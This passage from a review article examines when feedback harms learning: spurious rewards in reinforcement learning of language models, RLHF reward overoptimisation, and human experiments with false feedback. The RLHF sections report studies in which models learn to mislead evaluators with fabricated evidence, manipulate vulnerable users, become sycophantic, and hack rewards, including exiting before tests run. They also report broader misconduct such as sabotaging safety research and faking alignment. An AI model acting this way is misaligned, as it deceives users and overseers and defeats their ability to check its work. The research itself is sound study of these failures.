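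The comparison supports memorisation as an explanation, but the two tests differ in other ways. Better presentation or a different style of solution can improve scores less on long decimal arithmetic than on MATH-500. Random rewards might therefore have failed on the arithmetic because the model had no better existing approach to shift towards, rather than because it had no memorised answers to recall.

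In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside the model. They measured the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B during training on incorrect labels. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. On MATH-500, the model's perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the full text, including the question. In Llama and OLMo2, both rose. The Qwen result is consistent with a model getting better at retrieving particular answers while getting worse at modelling language in general.

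Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the frozen one, a layer at a time, to see where this restored the newly correct answers. The copying worked well up to layers 18–20, but its effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. They conclude that the middle layers trigger the recall of a stored answer and later layers adapt to it. They also report that strengthening or weakening specific connections in this circuit raised or lowered performance on the contaminated tests.

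Yan and colleagues assume part of their conclusion when they count every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised. The model might have got some of these right because it started to present its answers better. On LiveMathBench, scores rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and the use of existing abilities, so even in their account, memorisation isn't the only source of improvement.

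### The model's starting point

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong. In a group of 16 responses of which 8 are right, accurate rewards would give the right ones a combined score of 4 above the group average. Random rewards give them 0 on average, so the expected loss in score is 4. If 14 of the 16 are right, the expected loss is only 1.75, and the actual loss varies less around it.

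This helps explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less, but not why it would rise. In both cases, the expected loss is all that accurate rewards would have contributed, and a weak model with only 2 right responses also has an expected loss of 1.75. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model's losses come more from right answers that go unrewarded than from wrong ones that earn a reward, but that still doesn't give right answers an advantage on average.

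Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than their theoretical model. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model previously trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. The score also improved with clipping. The gains are therefore not unique to Qwen, although Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama model and the stronger reasoning model show signs of having seen MATH-500. A smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test gained less, so having seen the problems isn't enough by itself to produce gains this large.

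Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the contamination problem by generating new arithmetic word problems. They also used saved copies of OLMo2 from different points in its original training, so they could compare the same model at different stages:

- An early copy gained almost nothing from either correct or random rewards.
- A copy from the end of the main training phase gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random ones.
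- A copy from slightly later, after the developers had begun to train it on more carefully selected material, gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, starting from 13.5%.

The problems were new, so memorised answers can't explain the last result. Mao and colleagues argue that random rewards can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

They tested Chen and colleagues' account by training the two later copies on the same responses with the same random rewards. If only the number of correct responses mattered, both copies should have gained equally. But the more advanced copy gained 4.5 points against the other's 0.6 when both trained on the less advanced copy's responses, and 13.7 against 2.9 when both trained on the more advanced copy's responses.

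In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. The instruction made the model produce the kind of text that training could reinforce, although it gave no method for solving problems. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

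The best runs overstate what random rewards can do, because selecting them by test score uses the right answers, about which the rewards contain no information. The average effect also varied widely across 12 copies from the later phase, from a loss of 11.8 points of accuracy to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. For some copies, uninformative feedback was clearly worse than none.

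No single explanation fits all of these results. Memorisation probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it can't explain OLMo2's gain on new problems. The evidence on clipping conflicts. In every case where scores rose, the model could already do better than its frozen score indicated.

### Feedback in the prompt and the effect of trying again

A model can also receive feedback as text while it works on a problem, without any training. Its first attempt is then a misleading baseline, because feedback usually comes with another attempt. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If it receives a useless comment after each failure and stops when it succeeds, the comments will appear to have raised its success rate from 20% to 89%.

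In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models act as both students and teachers. After each wrong answer, the student received written comments from a teacher and tried again, for up to ten attempts. In the control condition, the student saw its earlier attempts but no comments. The table shows the average gain from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points.

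| Task | Retry without comments | Comments from the same model | Comments from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

In experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, retrying without comments produced 43% to 56% of the gain seen with the best teacher. A model's comments on its own work added only 1.5 to 6.0 points to what it gained by retrying. On the linguistic puzzles, final accuracy with these comments is slightly higher in the paper's table but slightly lower in its text. The best teacher added much more, but it was picked separately for each student, so the result may overstate what a teacher chosen in advance would add.

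Even the control condition contained some accurate feedback. An accurate verifier checked every attempt and ended the session at the first right answer, so a model asked to try again could infer that its last answer was wrong. This rule also meant that the teacher never commented on right answers, so the experiment can't show how often misleading comments would lead a model to abandon one.

An agent that judges its own progress has no such protection. Suppose it has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and keeps trying until it accepts its own answer. If it accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, its final answer is right 31% of the time. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, its final answer is right 20% of the time, the same as for a single attempt, however long it works. If it is overconfident in its mistakes and accepts 80% of wrong answers but only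 60% of right ones, the figure falls to 16%, so it would do better to submit its first answer without checking it.

### Matching the control to the claim

To show that training on a faulty reward was worse than no feedback, researchers must test the frozen model with a prompt and sampling settings that suit it. Frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 49.4% with the default prompt and 64.4% when told to begin with Python. If only the default prompt were tested, a training method that left the model at 60% would appear to have helped, even though the frozen model can score higher with a different prompt.

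Showing that the verdicts themselves caused the change also requires a comparison with a model trained on random rewards. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, the model whose verifier had a J of 0 effectively served as this control. It finished close to the frozen model, so the higher scores under better verifiers probably came from the verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which less accurate judges left a model worse than before training, but the results they cite include no such control.

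A random-reward control also matters when a model gets worse. Some Llama models lost accuracy when trained on random rewards alone, so if one of them loses a similar amount under a biased verifier, the bias may not be the cause. Random-reward runs vary so much that this comparison needs more than one, and the test problems should be new to the model.

When feedback is given in the prompt, the equivalent control is a retry without comments, with the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule. If an accurate verifier decides when to stop, the comparison measures what the comments add to the verifier's verdicts. A test of whether an agent's own judgement helps must let the agent decide when to stop and compare its final answer with its first.

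## Human approval as a reward: trained and deployed language models

Most requests to a language model have no answer key, so a verifier can't grade the responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead ask people which of two responses they prefer, and train the model to write responses people like. Before RLHF, the model has usually learned to imitate good example responses, and this starting model is the no-feedback baseline.

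### How raters' leanings enter the reward

Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers first train a reward model to predict them. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers response i to response j with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/β))

where R is a response's score and β sets how noisy the raters' choices are. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made. The language model then learns to write responses with high scores.

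The scores reflect everything that swayed the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people take shortcuts and approve flawed responses that are assertive, long or sycophantic (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

Suppose that, other things being equal, raters prefer right answers to wrong ones by two to one, and answers that agree with the user to answers that disagree by three to one. If β is 1, being right adds 0.69 to an answer's score and agreeing adds 1.10. A wrong answer that agrees with the user therefore outscores a right one that disagrees, even though the raters care about accuracy.

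A model that fully optimises this reward agrees with every opinion users express, so it is right as often as they are. If users are right 60% of the time, a model that started at 70% accuracy loses 10 percentage points, and one that started at 50% gains 10.

A bad response can thus earn a high score either because the reward model wrongly predicts what people would prefer, or because it correctly predicts that they will prefer that response to a better one.

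### When the reward model misjudges people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the first kind of error in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the score from the large one, which they call the gold reward.

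They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward fits

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

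reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and β (unrelated to the β above) reflects how quickly errors in the proxy erode that benefit. Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average gold reward at 0, so a negative R would mean that the feedback was worse than no feedback.

They describe the fall from the peak but don't report how many runs, if any, ended below 0. According to the formulas, R returns to 0 at twice the distance at which it peaked with best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times that distance with reinforcement learning.

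Best-of-n loses its benefit slowly as n grows, because the KL divergence is only log n − (n − 1)/n. If the gold reward peaks at n = 100, the model would have to write about five million responses to each question before the benefit was gone. Reinforcement learning moves the model away from its starting point much faster. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, a developer who trained for about three times as long as it took to reach the peak could end up with a model worse than the original.

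Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would only slow the rise, so it can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues suspect that optimisation mostly produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by the proxy's scores was "A sponge", but the best of 100 was a description of a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The gold reward was fallible too, since the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole but had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

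Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. This suggests a better starting model has less to gain from a faulty reward model and could fall below its starting level sooner.

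### What later work has changed

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues couldn't say precisely how the benefit depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain over the starting model:

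σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward among responses, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and gives the proxy's errors more room to do harm.

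Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward rose with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, as predicted, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. On the predicted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by about 10,000. These gains assume that the developer stops optimizing when the gold reward peaks, which requires access to the gold reward. The researchers selected or reweighted the starting model's responses, and didn't train a new policy or use human raters.

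*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It lists increasing length, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning as strategies that work together to raise the proxy reward. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), another review, cites 2025 work on choosing among sampled responses, which found that true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

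*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes two runs that trained models on scores from written checklists of criteria. On a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On a science test, the gold score fell 22 points. Both declines are measured from the peak, not from the starting model.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell below its starting level during training. Accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, although the model's KL divergence from its starting point was still small. By the end, 141 of 320 test questions had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, a net loss of 43 percentage points. The model's answers had also grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

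### When people prefer the worse answer

Gao and colleagues' experiments used a reward model in place of people, so they couldn't show what happens when people themselves are wrong. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs for difficult problems, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

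They trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit. The other used a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model. They noticed that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

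Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and were paid more for correct judgements. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
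| Evaluators' error rate, initial model | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, trained model | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, initial model | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, trained model | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed, so for task performance alone, this feedback was about as good as none. It did harm the people who had to decide whether to trust the outputs. They judged programs correctly 68.7% of the time with the initial model and 54.3% with the trained one. On questions with the task-specific reward, their accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The study had no group that worked without a model, so it doesn't show how well people would have done alone.

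Errors in the reward were probably the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The evaluators also spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The initial model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the errors that people usually look for. In one example, its program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program.

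A developer may not notice this by reading a few outputs, because they can make the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The study covered only two tasks and only models with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

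### Feedback from users

Developers can also use ratings from their product's users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

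A simple example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose an honest response earns a reward of 0.5 from every user, while a manipulative one earns 1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, honesty earns 0.50 on average, manipulating everyone earns −0.96, and manipulating only the vulnerable users earns 0.51. The gain over honesty is tiny, but a model that can tell users apart can get it without reducing its reward from other users. A developer who tested such a targeted strategy on typical users would see only honest responses.

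User ratings can contribute to problems in a deployed system, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

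The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

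A small change in weighting can reverse a model's preference. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest response 1 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the honest response scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. If the primary signal's weight falls to 35%, the flattering response scores higher, about 0.73 to 0.68.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely on measures like thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they share the bias of the reward they are supposed to check. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

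After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and failing to consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked a response at the time, not whether following its advice turned out well.

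The baseline for the update in this episode is an earlier model that had also learned from rewards, and the first account describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of OpenAI's training. The case is therefore evidence that additional feedback made a trained model worse, but not that feedback was worse than none. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the case also doesn't show how much of the harm came from the ratings.

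### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

A faulty reward may also change how a model behaves outside the task it trained on. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reported this effect with a reward based on programming tests rather than human approval. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describe later attempts to reproduce it with open models. The following account of Anthropic's study relies on how these two papers describe it.

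Anthropic's researchers first taught a model about ways to pass tests without solving the problem, either through hints in the prompt or by training it on invented documents that described the tricks. They then trained the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's production systems, where the tricks worked. The model learned to use them and also began to misbehave elsewhere. It cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader misconduct.

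The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheated on the tests, but it didn't start misbehaving in other ways. One explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding them for cheating also encourages other bad traits. If the instructions permit the cheating, it no longer implies bad character.

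Golechha and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot access the model or the details of its training, so the result might depend on either. The researchers also told the model about the tricks beforehand, and the documents they used to do this might have changed its behaviour by themselves.

Golechha and colleagues tested four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from the GPT-OSS family. They compared each with a model that received the same training with the tricks disabled. This is a comparison with more accurate feedback, so they also tested the models before reinforcement learning. The models learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the tricks, even though it asked them not to use them. But the effect on other behaviour was inconsistent:

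- With hints in the prompt, the most misaligned runs misbehaved in 4.0% to 6.4% of cases, averaged over several tests.
- With documents and no hints, the smaller Olmo model's averages were 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs, and the larger one's were 6.3% and 5.7%. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat.
- With both, all four models learned to cheat. Misconduct rose significantly in three of them and fell significantly in the largest GPT-OSS model.

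Most of the increase in the runs with documents alone came from one test, in which a model can frame a colleague for misconduct. The smaller Olmo model framed the colleague up to 65% of the time. The documents also made the two largest models misbehave more before any reinforcement learning, so comparing those models only with the originals would overstate the harm caused by the reward.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a program could pass only by cheating, for instance by exiting before the tests ran. The feedback had a negative Youden's index because correct programs failed and some wrong ones earned a reward. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Repairing the vulnerabilities prevented the rise, as did inoculation prompting. On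 this measure, training on the faulty reward was worse than giving no feedback, though the evidence comes from one model and one set of problems.

The two teams disagree about the remedy. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in their models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) supports inoculation prompting as a remedy for the cheating itself. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time when a line added to the training prompt encouraged cheating, but almost never once the researchers removed that line for testing. The experiment didn't measure whether other misconduct spread.

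Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking more favourably and kept this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored higher on misconduct (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models that had cheated without reading the documents (0.25 to 0.36). The difference remained when Jose and Stastny excluded the one test on which the documents alone had raised misconduct. The model's statements about cheating therefore poorly predicted how being rewarded for it would change its behaviour.

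## Laboratory experiments on people given false feedback

People sometimes do worse with feedback than without it, even when nobody has falsified it. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis by the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi, combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on their performance and people who didn't, based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the no-feedback group to about its 66th percentile, but it lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons.

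Chance can't account for so many negative effects. Each effect was estimated from about 39 observations on average. If feedback always helped by 0.41 and each study split 39 observations into two equal groups, only about a tenth of the results would fall below zero. Whether the feedback was good or bad news didn't explain the variation either, since Kluger and DeNisi found no difference, on average, between telling people about their successes and telling them about their failures.

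Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback can direct attention to the details of the task, to how hard the person is trying, or to what the result implies about them as a person, and that it becomes less effective as attention moves from the task to the self. They tested this by comparing studies that differed in many ways at once, so the pattern fits their theory but doesn't establish the cause. According to CEBMa's *REA Feedback Main Findings*, a review of evidence for managers, the effects they averaged came from 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants, so many people contributed to more than one effect. The average also doesn't isolate the effect of false feedback.

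### Accurate feedback that misleads, and empty praise that helps

Hammond, Summers and Deane found in 1973 that accurate feedback on outcomes harmed learning in multiple-cue judgement tasks, where people predict an outcome from several clues that are only loosely related to it, much as a doctor predicts the course of an illness from symptoms.

Feedback can make people's predictions worse than no feedback if they adjust to random variation in the outcomes. Suppose someone already knows the best prediction, and the outcomes scatter around it with a variance of 1. If they ignore the outcomes, their average squared error is 1. If they move their prediction halfway towards each new outcome, it rises to 1.33, because their predictions now vary randomly too.

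Noisy feedback doesn't always have this effect. In *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, Suri and colleagues, 2017), 6,537 people played an online game in which they opened boxes of money one at a time and won only if they stopped at the one with the most money. With seven boxes, even a perfect player loses about 38% of games, so a loss is often no sign of a mistake. The players still improved quickly and came close to the best possible results. After each game they saw what was in every box, which gave them more information than just learning whether they had won. The study had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much being told they had won or lost contributed to the improvement.

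Feedback can also help without containing any information. *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment by Hurlock on children doing arithmetic. One group received praise after every task and another received severe criticism, regardless of how well they had done. The praised children improved most and kept improving. Criticism worked as well as praise at first, but less well later.

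Hurlock had two groups without feedback. Children in a separate room didn't change. Those who sat in the same room as the children receiving feedback, but were ignored by the experimenter, improved at first and then declined. Being ignored while others receive feedback is therefore a different baseline from a setting where nobody receives any. Praised children did better than both groups. The praise didn't tell them which answers were right, so it presumably worked through motivation.

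### False verdicts in a visual task

Researchers have studied false feedback most closely with the vernier task. An observer briefly sees two vertical lines, one above the other, and says whether the lower one is slightly to the left or to the right. People can improve with practice.

In *The role of feedback in learning a vernier discrimination task*, Herzog and Fahle (1997) compared 49 observers under different kinds of feedback. Observers could improve without feedback, but not when the feedback was unrelated to their answers. By contrast, in the programming experiment described earlier, a language model whose verifier had a Youden's index (J) of 0 finished close to its no-feedback baseline. The no-feedback baselines differ because a person can learn from practice alone, while a frozen model can't.

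In other tasks, people don't improve without feedback. In *Perceptual learning to discriminate the intensity and spatial location of nociceptive stimuli*, people who practised telling painful stimuli apart improved within a single session only if they received feedback, although both groups practised a similar amount. *Differences in the Time Course of Learning* also found no significant improvement without feedback when people judged similar visual patterns, but its no-feedback group skipped the training and took only the tests. If people learn nothing without feedback, useless feedback can't leave them worse off by blocking their learning.

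Reversed feedback goes further than useless feedback by marking right answers wrong. Yang and colleagues gave it to 48 students in four groups of 12. Half the trials had large, easily seen offsets and always received accurate feedback. The other half, called targets, had medium offsets for two groups and small offsets for the other two. At each size, one group received reversed feedback on 80% of targets and the other on 20%. The students completed seven blocks of 20 trials with feedback, then five blocks without it. The table shows the percentage of right answers on the targets.

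| Targets and feedback | First block | Sixth or seventh block, with feedback | Twelfth block, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium offset, 80% reversed | 77.5 | 48.3 | 72.5 |
| Small offset, 80% reversed | 46.7 | 24.2 | 49.2 |
| Medium offset, 20% reversed | 89.2 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Small offset, 20% reversed | 74.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |

The students saw only one signal, the word "incorrect". If its absence counts as a reward, the mostly reversed feedback rewarded 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, which gives a J of −0.6. The students' accuracy fell, as it does in a language model trained with a negative J. But they recovered once the feedback stopped, even though nobody corrected them. A trained model doesn't recover in this way, because its policy doesn't change after the last update.

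The study had no group that never received feedback. The best substitute is to compare how the students given mostly reversed feedback performed during it and after it ended. They did clearly better afterward, though practice may account for some of the improvement. They also finished well behind the students given mostly accurate feedback, but they had been behind since the first block, which already included feedback.

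### Lost skill or a changed habit

Accuracy can fall because people have become worse at seeing the difference, or because they see it as well as before but answer differently. Suppose an observer's impression of the lower line's position averages 1 unit left of centre when the line is on the left and 1 unit right when it is on the right, with a standard deviation of 1. An observer who says "left" whenever the impression falls left of centre, and "right" otherwise, is correct 84% of the time for lines on either side.

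Suppose false feedback makes this person say "left" only when the impression is more than 1 unit to the left. They then judge 50% of the left lines correctly and 98% of the right ones. The feedback has moved their cut-off without changing their eyesight. If they had lost skill instead, accuracy would have dropped for both kinds of line.

Herzog and Fahle (1999), in *Effects of biased feedback on learning and deciding*, concluded that reversed feedback moves the cut-off between answers. Observers changed their answers to suit the feedback but didn't learn to see the wrongly labelled lines differently. When the experiment mixed three sizes of offset and reversed the feedback only for the smallest, answers to the larger ones changed too. *Dissecting the Roles of Supervised and Unsupervised Learning in Perceptual Discrimination Judgments* reports that manipulated feedback on impossible trials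 similarly shifted people's cut-off on trials they could get right. It also describes a vernier experiment in which participants developed opposite habits at different positions on the screen when the feedback at those positions was biased in opposite directions.

Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. The easy lines were hardly affected, so they argued that students had learned to misclassify the targets rather than changed how they made decisions. But moving the cut-off would also hardly affect the easy lines. The falls in their table correspond to cut-off shifts of about 0.6 and 0.8 standard deviations. If an easy line's average impression is 3 standard deviations from the cut-off, a shift of 0.8 lowers accuracy only from 99.9% to 98.6%.

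The experiment can't show whether the students became reluctant to say "left" or lost the ability to see the offset, because every target was offset to the left and either change would lower their scores. The score of 24.2% suggests reluctance, since a student who couldn't see the offset and guessed evenly would score 50%. If the harm was mostly reluctance, the quick recovery is easier to understand, because people can change how readily they give an answer faster than they can relearn a skill.

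*Modeling perceptual learning* argues that simple neural networks can't reproduce how people learn the vernier task and proposes a model with top-down influences on learning. Later models have had more success by using the learner's own answer as feedback when there is no external feedback.

### False scores

Unlike a false verdict on a single answer, a false score for a whole block of trials doesn't show people which answers to change, but it may still affect how much they learn. In 2009, Shibata and colleagues found that observers given scores that exaggerated their performance on a visual task learned better than observers given accurate scores. A possible explanation is that people combine the score with their own expectation of improvement, and this affects how fast they learn. The comparison with accurate scores doesn't establish whether inflated scores are better than no feedback.

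In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues asked 24 students to estimate, after every eight answers, how many they had got right. Half then received scores that roughly agreed with their estimates, and half received scores that contradicted them. For instance, a student who claimed seven or eight right answers would be told the number was five or six. Among students whose scores contradicted their estimates, accuracy on small offsets fell from 97.9% to 77.1%, then recovered to 91.7% after the scores stopped. The other students showed no significant change.

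The effect disappeared in a third experiment, which left out the easy lines and asked another 24 students whether the two lines were aligned. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 49.0% with contradictory scores, but also from 63.5% to 42.7% with scores that agreed with the students' estimates. Neither kind of score depended on actual performance. The experiment had no group without feedback, so we can't tell whether the scores caused the decline or the students got tired.

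### Telling workers they are better than they are

An evaluator may have reasons to give a false score. Rosaz (2010), in *Biased Information and Effort*, studied this with 112 students in Lyon, who played employers and employees for 20 rounds and changed partners between rounds. Each employee was equally likely to have low, medium or high ability (1, 3 or 5) but didn't know which. The employer, who profited from any extra effort, saw a signal of this ability that could be off by one and sent the employee a message about it.

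Employees of medium ability earned the most by working hard, which gave them 11 points compared with 9 for low effort. Employees of low ability who worked hard earned only 4 points, because they had no chance of a bonus. Those of high ability could get the bonus with medium effort. An employer therefore gained most by persuading every employee that their ability was medium.

In one version of the game, the message always matched the signal. In another, the employer could send a message one higher or one lower than the signal. Employers then reported the signal truthfully in 22% of messages, overstated it in 59% and understated it in 19%. High effort rose from 22% to 29% of decisions, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Employers earned more and employees earned less, but their combined earnings didn't change significantly.

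Rosaz compared false messages with truthful ones and had no group without messages. Given the payoffs, such a group should have chosen medium effort. The table compares the average earnings of employees who make the best use of what they know. The last row uses Rosaz's prediction that employers will send a message of 3 whenever they can and otherwise tell the truth.

| Messages | Employee | Employer | Total |
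|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.33 | 9.00 | 19.33 |
| Truthful | 11.11 | 8.33 | 19.44 |
| Misstated when it pays | 10.67 | 9.67 | 20.33 |

In theory, biased messages leave employees worse off than truthful ones but better off than none, in line with Blackwell's theorem. The employer, however, earns less from sending truthful messages than from staying silent. If an employer always overstated the signal by one, even an employee who believed every message would average 10.44, slightly more than with no message. The experiment limited how far a message could differ from the signal, so each message remained informative.

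In the experiment, employees' behavior fell between full rationality and full gullibility. Everyone who received a 3 worked hard when messages had to be truthful, but when employers could send false ones, only 41% worked hard and 38% chose low effort. Rosaz concludes that employees trusted the messages, but this drop suggests that many also discounted a 3.

Employees who received a 3 may not have discounted the message enough. Rosaz's figures imply that 68% of these messages came from employers who had seen a 2, so about a third of the employees who received a 3 had low ability. On average, high effort then earned about 8.6 points and low effort 9, so employees lost points by trusting the message.

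Charging employers the equivalent of five cents for each false message raised the share of truthful messages from 22% to 60%, and the rate of high effort returned to 22%. Many of the false messages sent when there was no charge had no strategic value, and messages of this kind fell the most.

### Denied rewards and undeserved ones

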